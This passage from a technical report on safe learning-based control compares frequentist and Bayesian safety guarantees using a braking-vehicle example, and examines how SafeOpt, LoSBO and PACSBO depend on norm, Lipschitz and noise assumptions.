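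Over 1,000 rounds, Saligrama's standard risk level is 1/1,000², or one in a million. To treat a device as healthy at this level, the controller would need an estimate 4.75 standard errors below the value for a worn device. Even with all the evidence it can safely collect, it would recognise a healthy device only 0.3 per cent of the time. Otherwise, it must stay within the budget for a worn device and can earn about 63 over the run, compared with 1,000 for a controller that knows the device is healthy.

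Further rounds do not help, because the available evidence depends on the headroom and not on time. Larger commands would settle the question, but by the time the controller receives the result, a worn device has no safe option left.

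## Frequentist coverage and Bayesian credibility

The kernel bounds and confidence sequences assume that the true system is fixed and the measurements are random. The grid bound of Lederer and colleagues assumes that the true function is also random, drawn from a Gaussian process. Both kinds of bound hold "with probability at least 1 − δ", but the δ chance of failure covers only unusual measurements in the first kind, while in the second it also covers unusual true functions.

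### The two definitions

Suppose the vehicle uses its measurements y to compute a lower limit L for its braking strength θ, and then enters at √(2DL). It hits the wall exactly when L is larger than θ. A 95 per cent guarantee for L can have two meanings:

- Frequentist coverage of 95 per cent means that P(L(Y) ≤ θ | θ) ≥ 0.95 for every possible θ. The braking strength is fixed. The measurements Y are random, and so is the limit that the vehicle computes from them.
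- Bayesian credibility of 95 per cent means that P(θ ≥ L(y) | Y = y) ≥ 0.95. The measurements y and the limit are fixed. The braking strength is random and follows the posterior, which combines the prior with the observed data.

An engineer can check the frequentist coverage claim by repeating test stops with one vehicle, but checking the Bayesian credibility claim requires many vehicles drawn from the prior that all produced the same measurements.

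The two are easy to confuse because they sometimes give the same number. If all braking strengths are equally plausible under the prior, the posterior is a normal distribution around the average θ̂ with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². The lower 95 per cent credible limit is then θ̂ − 0.33 m/s², the same as the frequentist limit. With any other prior, the limits differ.

### A vehicle from a known population

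Suppose the manufacturer has tested many vehicles of this type and found that their braking strengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 7 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s². The controller uses this distribution as its prior. As before, it has 25 measurements with a noise standard deviation of 1 m/s², so the variance of their average is 0.04, and the variance of the prior is 0.09.

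The posterior mean weights the two sources by the inverse of their variances, which gives (4 × 7 + 9θ̂)/13. The posterior variance is 0.09 × 0.04/0.13 = 0.0277, so the standard deviation is 0.166 m/s². The lower 95 per cent credible limit is therefore

L = (28 + 9θ̂)/13 − 1.645 × 0.166 = (28 + 9θ̂)/13 − 0.274.

Now hold the true braking strength fixed and let only the measurements vary. Write θ̂ = θ + e, where the error e has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². The vehicle hits the wall if L > θ, and rearranging gives

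e > 0.395 + (4/9)(θ − 7).

A weaker vehicle therefore needs a smaller measurement error to cause a collision:

| True braking strength | Vehicles at or below this strength | Smallest error that causes a collision | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 m/s² | 98% | 0.66 m/s² | 0.05% |
| 7.3 m/s² | 84% | 0.53 m/s² | 0.4% |
| 7.0 m/s² | 50% | 0.40 m/s² | 2.4% |
| 6.7 m/s² | 16% | 0.26 m/s² | 9.5% |
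| 6.4 m/s² | 2.3% | 0.13 m/s² | 26% |
| 6.0 m/s² | 0.04% | −0.05 m/s² | 60% |

In the last row, even perfect measurements would not help. If the average is exactly 6, the prior pulls the estimate up to 6.31, and the credible limit is 6.03. The vehicle then needs 50.3 m to stop.

The credible limit is nevertheless correct. When θ also varies according to the prior, e − (4/9)(θ − 7) is normally distributed with variance 0.04 + (16/81) × 0.09 = 0.0578 and standard deviation 0.240. This quantity exceeds 0.395, or 1.645 standard deviations, with probability 5 per cent. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles from this factory would average 50 collisions, which matches the guarantee.

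The weakest 16 per cent of the vehicles cause more than half of these collisions. The frequentist limit θ̂ − 0.33 also gives an average of 50 collisions, but every vehicle then has the same 5 per cent risk.

The vehicle in this report's running example, with a braking strength of 6 m/s², would be about one in 2,300 in this population, so an average over the population may give its owner little assurance.

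### Limits that are known to be wrong

Frequentist coverage has the opposite problem, because it describes a procedure before the data arrive and can conflict with what the engineer knows afterwards. For example, an absurd procedure could roll a 20-sided die and report a lower limit on braking strength of 100 m/s² if the die shows 20, and zero otherwise. For every realistic braking strength, this limit is correct in exactly 95 per cent of repetitions, but anyone who sees a 20 knows that the limit is wrong.

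The same can happen with a sensible procedure. Suppose the tyres and road surface cannot produce a deceleration above 6.2 m/s², and the true value is 6. The frequentist limit θ̂ − 0.33 is above 6.2 whenever the average of the measurements is above 6.53, which happens in about 0.4 per cent of data sets. The engineer then has a "95 per cent" lower limit that no vehicle can reach. If the true value were 6.2, the limit would be above 6.2 every time it failed, which would happen in 5 per cent of data sets.

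Replacing such a limit with 6.2 removes the contradiction, but it is still dangerous because the vehicle would enter at the highest speed that the best possible brakes allow and would stop in time only if it had those brakes. A Bayesian analysis with a prior that ends at 6.2 always gives a lower limit below 6.2, because the posterior excludes impossible values.

Less extreme data cause the same problem to a lesser degree. The next table again uses the factory's population and the frequentist limit, but with the measurements held fixed. It shows what share of vehicles with the same average θ̂ would crash using this limit.

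| Average of the measurements | Frequentist limit | Probability of a collision, given this average |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² | Under 0.01% |
| 7.0 m/s² | 6.67 m/s² | 2.4% |
| 7.6 m/s² | 7.27 m/s² | 19% |
| 8.0 m/s² | 7.67 m/s² | 45% |

An average of 8 is rare in this population and usually means the measurements were too high. An engineer who knows the population can see this before the vehicle sets off. The frequentist limit does not account for this, because its 5 per cent is an average over all the data sets the vehicle could have produced.

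So for each true system, the frequentist limit has the stated risk on average over data sets, while for each data set, the credible limit has the stated risk on average over true systems. (Conformal prediction sets typically average over the calibration data and the new case together.)

### Two kinds of bound for unknown functions

The same choice arises when the unknown is a function, such as braking strength at different temperatures. The 2021 RKHS bound of Fiedler and colleagues has frequentist coverage because, for every fixed function with norm at most B, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the noise.

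The grid bound of Lederer and colleagues, which also assumes normally distributed noise, limits the error at every state x to

√(2 ln(M/δ)) × σ(x) + γ

with probability at least 1 − δ, where M is the number of grid points and γ covers the gaps between them. The probability now includes the draw of the function, so the bound need not hold with probability 1 − δ for any particular function.

The difference between the two guarantees is clear when measurements are exact. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, explain that without noise, the posterior standard deviation σ(x) is also the largest possible prediction error at x for any function with an RKHS norm of 1. For a function with a norm of at most B, the error is therefore certain to be at most B·σ(x). Suppose the vehicle knows its braking strength at 10 °C exactly, and B =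 2.3 as in the earlier example. At 15 °C, σ is 0.80 m/s², so the prediction is certain to be within 1.83 m/s² of the truth. The 95 per cent Bayesian interval is ±1.56 m/s². Removing the noise reduces the norm-based bound's δ to zero, but the Bayesian interval still has a 5 per cent chance of failure because the function is still random in the Bayesian model.

With noisy data, the Bayesian bound needs a Lipschitz constant instead of the norm limit B. If this constant comes from the prior and holds with probability 1 − δ_L, the total failure probability is at most δ + δ_L.

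For the temperature example, with a range of 0 to 40 °C and δ_L = 1 per cent, the formula of Lederer and colleagues gives a Lipschitz constant of about 20 m/s² per degree. This is extremely conservative, because slopes under this prior have a standard deviation of only 0.2. But the constant matters little, because the analysis can use a very fine grid. With a grid distance of 0.00001 degrees, M is about 4 million. For a δ of 4 per cent, the multiplier is 6.07, and γ is about 0.05 m/s².

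With 25 measurements at 10 °C, the Bayesian margin at that temperature is 1.24 m/s², compared with 1.05 m/s² for the RKHS bound with B = 2.3 and the same total risk of 5 per cent. If the prediction is 6 m/s², the vehicle enters at 21.8 m/s with the Bayesian bound and 22.3 m/s with the RKHS bound. A large enough norm limit B would make the RKHS margin the larger of the two. The Bayesian assumption therefore does not always give a smaller margin, even though it requires the engineer to accept a probability distribution as well.

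### Why neither assumption includes the other

Lederer and colleagues argue that their assumptions are weaker than those of the RKHS bounds because the RKHS is small compared with the set of functions that the Gaussian process can approximate, and shrinks as the kernel becomes smoother. They are right about the sizes of the sets, but a larger set does not make a probabilistic bound stronger for each function in it.

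For the usual kernels, a function drawn from a Gaussian process lies outside the kernel's own RKHS with probability one. Kanagawa and colleagues give an intuitive reason. A draw can be written as a sum of infinitely many basis functions, each multiplied by an independent standard normal variable. The squared RKHS norm of the first m terms is the sum of m squared normal variables, so it averages m. The norm therefore keeps growing as terms are added, and is typically about 5 after 25 terms and 100 after 10,000. They stress that this is not a proof, because the sum converges to the draw in a weaker sense than the RKHS norm requires. The proof uses Driscoll's zero-one law, under which a draw belongs to a given RKHS with probability either one or zero.

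This has consequences in both directions:

- An RKHS bound does not cover typical draws from the prior, however large B is, because their norm is infinite.
- A Bayesian bound would remain true even if it failed for every function in the RKHS, because the prior gives all of those functions together a probability of zero.

The second consequence is a logical possibility, not a prediction. Draws have much in common with functions in the RKHS. Under a squared-exponential kernel, both are infinitely differentiable, and Kanagawa and colleagues show that the draws belong to spaces only slightly larger than the RKHS. They conclude that the two approaches do not contradict each other. But similarity is not enough for a safety guarantee, because the theorem covers only functions that meet its assumption.

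The Bayesian bound also covers fewer functions than Lederer and colleagues suggest. They write that the sample functions of the squared-exponential kernel correspond to the continuous functions. Draws from this prior can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function, but each draw is infinitely differentiable. If braking strength has a kink at 0 °C, where water on the road freezes, the true curve is neither a draw from the prior nor a member of the kernel's RKHS, so neither theorem applies directly.

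For some kernels, an engineer can connect the two assumptions. Matérn kernels have a smoothness parameter, and with one input, draws are half a degree less smooth than functions in the same kernel's RKHS. A draw from a Matérn process with smoothness 5/2 therefore belongs to the RKHS of the Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2. Its norm there is finite but random. The engineer could choose a B that the norm exceeds with a probability of 1 per cent, use the rougher kernel for the regression, and add this 1 per cent to δ. The RKHS theorem would then give a bound for draws, though probably with a wider margin.

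The notation in the literature can hide the distinction. In their survey, Scampicchio and colleagues separate credible regions from bounds for functions in an RKHS, but then write the bounds from bandit research, including those that depend on an RKHS norm, as probabilities under the Gaussian process posterior. In the norm-based theorems, the probability is over the noise. It cannot be a posterior probability, because the posterior assigns zero probability to the function having a norm below B.

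### Bayesian forward invariance

Some recent work makes the Bayesian meaning explicit for whole trajectories. Like the robust invariant sets described earlier, a forward invariant set is one that the system never leaves after starting in it. Leung and Paré (2025), in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, define a Bayesian version. Let θ now stand for a complete model of the system. A set S is (1 − η)-Bayesian forward invariant if, from every starting state in S,

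P(the trajectory of model θ stays in S at all times | data) ≥ 1 − η.

The probability is over the posterior distribution of models. The closed-loop models contain no random disturbances, so θ and the starting state determine the whole trajectory. So 1 − η is the posterior weight of the models whose trajectories stay safe forever. It is not the share of runs that end safely, and it does not fall with time. If the real system is one of the unsafe models, every run from the same starting state produces the same violation.

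The proof applies the four-step argument for the braking vehicle to a credible set, which is a set of models with posterior probability of at least 1 − η. The controller chooses inputs that keep a barrier function nonnegative under every model in the set, so the system is safe at all times under each of them. The same credible set can be used for every starting state.

Leung and Paré apply this to mechanical systems whose stored energy is unknown. The energy affects both how the system moves and which states count as safe, because a specification may limit the energy itself. They therefore use one credible set for the energy, with failure probability η_ptB, and another for the motion, with failure probability η_dr. By the union bound, the system is safe with a posterior probability of at least 1 − (η_dr + η_ptB). With 0.05 for each, this lower bound is 90 per cent. They also show results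 with 0.5 for each, where the lower bound is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

In the braking example, let S be the set of all combinations of speed v and distance d for which v²/(2L) ≤ d, where L is the credible limit from the factory's prior. A vehicle that brakes fully from any state in S stops in time if θ ≥ L, so S is 95 per cent Bayesian forward invariant. Yet for a vehicle with a true braking strength of 6 m/s², 60 per cent of data sets would produce an S that the vehicle can leave, hitting the wall even under full braking.

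A simulation tests credibility if it draws a new system from the prior in each trial, and frequentist coverage if it keeps the system fixed. Leung and Paré simulated a mass on a spring and, in each trial, drew new measurement noise, trained a Gaussian process on 20 observations and recorded whether the controlled system violated its limits. They describe this as validating credibility, but the mass and spring were the same in every trial, so the violation rate measures frequentist coverage for that one system. In the braking example, testing only a vehicle that brakes at 7 m/s² would give a violation rate of 2.4 per cent, and testing only one that brakes at 6 m/s² would give 60 per cent, although both tests use the same correct credible limit.

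In their experiment, the violation rate rose with the permitted total risk, fell with more training data, and responded more to the energy budget than to the motion budget. These results are still useful evidence of how the controller behaves on a spring with that stiffness, but they show little about other systems under the prior.

Fiedler and colleagues tested their frequentist bound by generating 50 functions from an RKHS, holding each one fixed and drawing 10,000 data sets from it. With the correct kernel, the bound contained the whole function every time, even with δ set to 10 per cent. They warn that the results of such tests depend on how the researcher generates the functions, because the theorem covers all functions with a bounded norm and a generator may favour certain shapes.

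### When the two agree

With enough data, the prior matters less. The factory's prior has as much weight as about 11 measurements, since 1/0.09 is 11.1. It therefore has a strong influence on a vehicle with 25 measurements but hardly any on one with 10,000. The next table gives the probability of a collision when the vehicle uses the 95 per cent credible limit:

| Number of measurements | True braking strength 7 m/s² | True braking strength 6 m/s² |
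|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.4% | 60% |
| 100 | 4.1% | 27% |
| 400 | 4.8% | 13% |
| 2,500 | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 6.2% |

Both columns approach 5 per cent. More generally, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, credible intervals have approximately the stated coverage in large samples if the model has a fixed, finite number of parameters and meets certain regularity conditions, and the prior does not rule out values near the truth. *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* (2015) describes the theorem as the frequentist justification for Bayesian uncertainty in such problems.

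The theorem does not give a sample size at which the agreement is good enough. For a vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s², the risk after 400 test stops is still more than twice the stated risk.

The agreement can fail altogether if there are infinitely many unknowns, as in Gaussian process regression. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015) cite Cox (1993) and Freedman (1999) for early examples of credible sets with very bad or misleading coverage. These examples used the white noise model, perhaps the simplest model with infinitely many unknowns, which amounts to one noisy measurement of each coefficient in an infinite series. *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016) notes that even in this model, with normal priors, a credible set's coverage can tend to zero as the data become more precise.

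A finite example shows how this can happen. Suppose a road has many stretches, each with its own braking strength. The prior treats the strengths as independent, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s² around a known mean. The vehicle has one measurement from each stretch, with a noise standard deviation of 1 m/s². It computes a 95 per cent credible ball around the posterior mean for all the strengths jointly. The table gives the ball's frequentist coverage when every true strength differs from the prior mean by the same amount.

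| Number of stretches | Each differs by 1.0 m/s² | Each differs by 1.1 m/s² | Each differs by 1.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 95% | 90% |
| 10 | 97% | 94% | 69% |
| 100 | 97% | 85% | Under 1% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 23% | Practically 0% |

For one stretch, a difference of 1.5 is unremarkable and the interval usually contains the truth. Under the prior, the average squared difference over 1,000 stretches is almost certain to be close to 1. The ball's size depends on this, so the ball is too small to contain the truth even if the differences are just 10 per cent larger than expected.

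If the number of stretches stayed fixed, more measurements from each one would eventually restore the coverage. In a model with infinitely many unknowns, however, more data also make it possible to estimate finer details of the function, so the number of relevant unknowns grows with the sample. The prior determines the uncertainty about these details.

According to Szabó and colleagues, credible sets typically have good coverage if the prior is rougher than the true function. If the prior is smoother, the sets can be far too small and have zero coverage. In the example with many stretches, a prior that expects larger differences than the real ones gives a ball that is too large, which is inefficient but safe.

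An engineer who knows how smooth the true function is can therefore choose a slightly rougher prior or enlarge the credible set by a suitable factor. Without that knowledge, no method can produce sets that are both valid for all functions and as narrow as possible for each one. According to a second discussion of the paper (2015), credible sets that adapt to an unknown smoothness can have good coverage only for a subset of functions. An engineer who fits the kernel's parameters to the data, as is common in control, is attempting this kind of adaptation.

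These results are about large samples and sets that cover a whole function, so they do not imply that a particular Gaussian process controller has poor coverage. But they rule out the argument that the prior stops mattering with enough data.

### The case for each in safety

The best argument for frequentist coverage is that it protects every system that meets the assumptions, including the unusual ones. A regulator who approves a braking controller does not know which vehicles will be weak, and low risk in the strong vehicles does not help the people in a weak one. A frequentist limit keeps each vehicle's risk at or below 5 per cent. The regulator also need not trust a prior chosen by a manufacturer that profits from higher speeds.

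Fiedler and colleagues add that robust control needs a set that contains the one real system with high probability. A Bayesian guarantee, which averages over systems drawn from a prior, does not directly provide this. But a frequentist bound with an invented B is no more objective than a Bayesian bound with an invented prior.

The case for credibility is strongest when the prior describes a real population and data are scarce. If the factory has measured thousands of vehicles, the 5 per cent is the actual share of its vehicles that will crash. After four test stops, the credible limit averages 6.58 m/s² across the factory's vehicles and the frequentist limit averages 6.18 m/s², which correspond to entry speeds of 25.6 and 24.9 m/s. A new vehicle with no measurements can still use a credible limit of 6.51 m/s², whereas the frequentist method gives no limit beyond a known physical minimum.

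Credibility also concerns the operator's decision, because the operator has one data set and wants to know the risk of driving now. A frequentist limit can leave a 45 per cent risk after unusual measurements, as in the example above, and the stated 95 per cent does not reflect that risk.

A credible limit also remains valid if the engineers use the measurements to decide when to stop. Suppose they again continue until the limit exceeds 6 m/s². Among the vehicles from the factory's population for which they stop, 5 per cent have a true strength below their limit, and this holds for any stopping rule. However, a vehicle with a strength of exactly 6 m/s² will still always crash, and the chance that at least one of the limits computed during a run is too high can exceed 5 per cent.

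There is also a practical argument for the Bayesian assumption for Gaussian processes. In *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021) choose the prior to agree with known limits on how fast the function can change, which an engineer is more likely to know than an RKHS norm.

*Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) describes the choice between the two approaches as "truly a question of model selection". This is reasonable for prediction. In safety applications, the choice also determines whether the guarantee leaves the weak vehicles or the unlucky data sets unprotected, and an engineer may not want to accept either.

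In the braking example, the controller can provide both guarantees by using the lower of the two limits. This is the frequentist limit when the average of the measurements is below 7.18 m/s², and the credible limit otherwise. The risk is then at most 5 per cent both for each vehicle over repeated data sets and for each data set over the population. At an average of 7 m/s², the entry speed is only 0.1 m/s lower than with the credible limit alone.

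The same approach works for the two Gaussian process bounds, because both are centred on the same prediction. A controller that uses the larger margin at each temperature has a failure probability of at most 5 per cent if the true function either has an RKHS norm of at most B or is a draw from the prior. At 10 °C, the controller uses a margin of 1.24 m/s² instead of 1.05 m/s².

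## Guarantees that hold only if the prior or the smoothness bound is right

If the true function neither has a small enough norm nor is a draw from the prior, even the larger of the two Gaussian process margins comes with no guarantee. Every guarantee discussed so far has the same logical form:

If A, then P(unsafe) ≤ δ.

Here A stands for everything the proof assumes, such as a norm limit, a prior or a noise distribution. The failure probability δ accounts for the chance of unrepresentative data when A is true, but not for the chance that A is false.

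### What a false assumption does to the stated risk

In the braking example, the measurement noise has a mean of zero. Suppose instead that the sensor has a calibration error and reads 0.3 m/s² too high, which is 5 per cent of the true value of 6. The vehicle doesn't know this and subtracts the usual margin for its chosen δ. The table gives the actual probability of a collision:

| Number of measurements | Actual risk with a stated risk of 5% | Actual risk with a stated risk of one in a million |
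|---|---|---|
| 25 | 44% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 91% | 4% |
| 2,500 | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |

More data make the vehicle less safe, because the margin shrinks with the standard error while the calibration error stays the same. With 25 measurements, the strict margin covers most of the calibration error, but the risk is still almost 600 times the stated risk. An engineer cannot detect the calibration error from the measurements alone, since adding 0.3 to all of them leaves their spread unchanged. Detecting it requires other evidence, such as stopping distances measured with a tape.

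### Adding the doubt about the assumption

An engineer who is not certain of A can include this doubt in the total risk:

P(unsafe) = P(A) × P(unsafe given A) + P(not A) × P(unsafe given not A) ≤ δ + P(not A).

The inequality replaces the risk given A with δ and assumes the worst, certain failure, if A is false.

If δ is one in a million and the engineer has a 1 per cent doubt about A, the total risk is at most 0.010001, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt. Reducing δ to one in a billion would lower this bound by only one in a million, but with 25 measurements and an estimate of 6 m/s², it would also reduce the entry speed from 22.5 to 21.9 m/s. Halving the doubt would lower the bound about 5,000 times as much without changing the speed. If A consists of several assumptions, the doubts about them add up, so five assumptions with 1 per cent doubt each can contribute up to 5 per cent.

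The sum is valid only if the risk given A is at most δ. For a frequentist guarantee, this holds if the engineer assesses the doubt about A before seeing the data, because the guarantee covers every system that satisfies A. After unusual measurements, the risk given A can be much higher than δ, as the calculations with the factory's prior showed. The sum is also invalid if the engineer, after seeing the data, picks whichever assumption permits the desired speed.

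A false assumption does not always cause an accident. If the engineer can show that the risk of an accident is at most 10 per cent when A is false, a 1 per cent chance that A is false adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the total risk. That limit is still 1,000 times a δ of one in a million.

Another way to reduce the doubt is to assume less. A vehicle that enters at 20 m/s stops within 50 m if it brakes at 4 m/s² or more. This guarantee needs no measurements and has a δ of zero, but it still depends on an assumption about the brakes. An unconditional guarantee would need an A that cannot be false. Engineers can come close to this only for the parts of a procedure they control, such as the random numbers a computer draws.

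### Which assumptions data can check

For a controller based on Gaussian processes, A usually contains five assumptions:

| Assumption | What data can show | What data cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel and length scale | Which of several length scales fits the measurements better | That the true function belongs to the kernel's RKHS |
| Limit on the RKHS norm | That the limit is too low | That the limit is high enough |
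| Lipschitz constant | That the constant is too low | That the function is not steeper between the measurements |
| Noise type and scale | The spread of repeated measurements at one input | A constant bias, or that the noise never exceeds a hard limit |
| Initial safe set | Whether the settings tried so far appeared safe | That an untried setting is safe |

The noise limit is the easiest assumption to check. If 299 independent repetitions at one input all stay within the supposed limit, an engineer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that less than 1 per cent of noise values there exceed it. No finite number of repetitions can show that none ever will. Checking the initial safe set has a different problem, because testing a setting that turns out to be unsafe is already a violation.

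An error in one assumption can also invalidate another. The temperature kernel from the earlier example has a length scale of 5 degrees, and the curve it gives when centred at one temperature has an RKHS norm of 1. If the engineer enters a length scale of 7 degrees instead, the same curve has a norm of 1.9. At about 7.1 degrees and above, the norm is infinite, so no finite bound on it can hold. Fiedler and colleagues warn about this kind of mismatch and add that, in practice, algorithms often adjust the length scale while they run.

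### Why measurements give no upper limit on the norm

Finitely many exact measurements do give a lower limit on the RKHS norm. The true function passes through the measured points, so its norm is at least the smallest norm of any function that does. The earlier norm figures for a swing in braking strength are lower limits of this kind.

No such calculation gives an upper limit, because the function can take any value between the measured points. Suppose exact measurements of the vehicle's braking strength at 10 °C and 15 °C both equal the prior mean of 6 m/s². The smoothest function through these points is constant, and its deviation from the prior mean has a norm of zero. A function that dips by 1 m/s² at 12.5 °C and recovers by 15 °C also fits the data, but its deviation has a norm of at least 5.7. For a dip of 2 m/s² the norm is at least 11.5, and it grows without limit as the dip deepens.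 A measurement at 12.5 °C would rule out these dips but not narrower ones.

With noisy measurements, even the lower limit is uncertain, because noise makes the data look rougher than the function. The norm of the prediction, by contrast, can underestimate the function's norm. In an example from *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), it approaches the true norm from below as data accumulate, so a controller that relied on it would be too optimistic.

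The limit therefore has to come from prior knowledge. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic knowledge about a system into a number. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), a later summary for control engineers, that engineers currently cannot reliably derive a limit from the knowledge they usually have. Research on estimating the norm continues. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) uses a fine grid to check the error bound from such an estimate in an example with 50 data points.

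Choosing a very high limit is not a good solution. In the temperature example, raising the limit from 2.3 to 5 lowers the entry speed at 10 °C from 22.3 to 21.0 m/s. At 15 °C, the margin becomes 6.5 m/s², which exceeds the predicted braking strength of 6 m/s², so the controller cannot certify any speed.

### SafeOpt with a wrong norm limit

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, shows how much can depend on these assumptions. Engineers and medical researchers have used algorithms of this type to tune controllers, train robots and adjust deep brain stimulation. A setting is safe if its performance is at or above a threshold. The search works as follows:

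1. The user provides at least one setting that is known to be safe, together with a Lipschitz constant for the performance.
2. After each trial, a Gaussian process gives a lower and an upper limit on the performance at every setting.
3. The algorithm adds a setting to the safe set if a nearby safe setting has a high enough lower limit. For example, if the lower limit is 0.3 above the threshold and performance can fall by at most 0.1 per unit, every setting within 3 units is safe.
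4. Within the safe set, the algorithm considers settings that might be the best and settings that might help to enlarge the set. It tries the most uncertain of these.

The settings that help enlarge the set are often near its edge. If a lower limit is too high, the set can include unsafe settings, and the algorithm may soon try one.

Fiedler and colleagues tested both the error bound and the algorithm. To test the bound, they generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With the scaling factor β fixed at 2, the bound failed at one or more points in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

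With this average, the standard deviation can be this large only if, for many functions, the bound fails in nearly all data sets or in almost none. Whether a factor of 2 is enough therefore depends much more on the function than on the noise, so new measurements would rarely correct the problem.

The test was also harder than many applications because, according to the description, the measured inputs lay between 0 and 1 but the bound had to hold from −2 to 2. Far from the data, a factor of 2 allows the function to deviate from zero by at most 2, whereas a function with a norm of 10 can deviate by up to 10.

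The researchers then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. The next table shows the results for four versions of the algorithm. Final performance measures how far the recommended setting is above the safety threshold, as a share of the greatest possible distance.

| Version of SafeOpt | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that did not start | Final performance |
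|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Proven β, norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Proven β, norm limit 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Proven β, norm limit 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

With β fixed at 2, the worst function had the 2,862 unsafe runs mentioned earlier. With a norm limit of 2.5 and a δ of 1 per cent, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function were unsafe, more than 13 times the stated risk. The guarantee is frequentist, so the 1 per cent limit applies to each function. Averaged over all functions, the share of unsafe runs was below 1 per cent, so a test that reported only the average would have wrongly suggested that the guarantee held.

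The correct limit prevented all violations, but almost a third of the runs did not start. Doubling the limit raised this share to two thirds. A user who doesn't know the norm has to guess a limit, which may be unsafe or make the algorithm useless.

All these functions are synthetic, randomly generated from the same kernel that the algorithm used. The percentages show that violations can happen under fairly favourable conditions, but not how often they would happen on a real robot. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that fixed factors have worked in published applications, but object that users cannot find a suitable factor by trial and error, because SafeOpt is intended for systems where no failure is acceptable.

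They also tested a length scale four times too long and again found violations. Their figures for this test are inconsistent, because they report violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs but only 9.43 per cent of runs on the worst function.

### Limits on slope and noise instead of a norm

Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative called Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). It assumes a Lipschitz constant L for the true function and a hard limit E on the noise. After measuring a value y at one setting, it treats a second setting at distance d as safe if

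y − E − L × d ≥ threshold.

The true value at the measured setting is at least y − E, because the noise cannot exceed E. The function can fall by at most L × d over a distance d, so the value at the second setting is at or above the threshold.

For example, suppose the vehicle may brake only at temperatures where its braking strength is at least 4.5 m/s². It measures 6.3 m/s² at 10 °C, the measurement noise never exceeds 1 m/s², and braking strength changes by at most 0.1 m/s² per degree. Then braking strength at a temperature d degrees from 10 °C is at least 6.3 − 1 − 0.1d. This is at least 4.5 when d is at most 8, so every temperature from 2 to 18 °C is safe.

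LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to decide which safe setting to try next. A wrong kernel or length scale may slow the search but cannot make it unsafe, so users can tune β freely. The guarantee is deterministic, so δ is zero and the total risk is at most P(not A), where A now consists of the slope limit, the noise limit and the initial safe set.

A noise limit that is too low can do considerable damage because LoSBO keeps every setting that any measurement has certified. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², and the engineer sets E to 2 m/s². A single measurement has a 2.3 per cent chance of being too high by more than E, but the chance that at least one of 25 measurements is too high by that much is 44 per cent. The highest measurement determines how far the safe set extends, and LoSBO does not correct it by averaging it with the others. A violation may not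 follow, but the proof no longer rules one out.

In the experiments, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in 0.018 per cent of runs, and reached a final performance of 90.90 per cent. It did better than every version of SafeOpt in the table. However, Fiedler and colleagues calculated the Lipschitz constant from the known test function, added 10 per cent, and bounded the noise. The experiments therefore test how well LoSBO searches when its assumptions are true. There is no proof that LoSBO always finds the best reachable setting, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore properly in some unusual cases.

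Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are also unknown, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as difficult as estimating an RKHS norm. They are right that finite data cannot confirm either, but engineers can understand a Lipschitz constant more easily. Hardly anyone could judge whether an RKHS norm of 2.3 is plausible, whereas someone who knows tyres can judge a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 m/s² per degree, and may be able to derive a limit from physics or a detailed simulation.

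### Estimating the norm with random functions

PACSBO ("probably approximately correct safe Bayesian optimization") still uses a bound on the RKHS norm but estimates it from the data. A neural network makes a first estimate. The algorithm then generates random functions that fit the measurements to within the noise and calculates their norms. It accepts the estimate if it is at least the average of these norms plus a statistical margin. Otherwise it generates more random functions and, if the estimate still fails, eventually multiplies it by a safety factor chosen by the user.

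In a simple example with a true norm of 1, PACSBO required a norm limit of at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The pattern is sensible, but the theorem behind it assumes that the true norm is no larger than the expected norm of the random functions. The statistical margin covers only the error in estimating that expected norm from a finite number of random functions. With 5,000 functions and a δ of 10 per cent, the margin is 1.7 per cent of the range of their possible norms. Generating more functions shrinks the margin but provides no further information about the real system.

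Each random function is a sum of kernel copies multiplied by random coefficients, and the user sets the coefficients' range. A narrow range gives smooth functions and a low norm limit. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that some true functions violate the assumption, especially if they have a very large norm, there are few measurements and the coefficient range is too narrow. In one simulation with a narrow range, PACSBO still made no unsafe trials, while SafeOpt with a norm limit that was too low did. The researchers caution that the probabilistic bound can lose its value with such a range, so safety then depends on the neural network's estimate.

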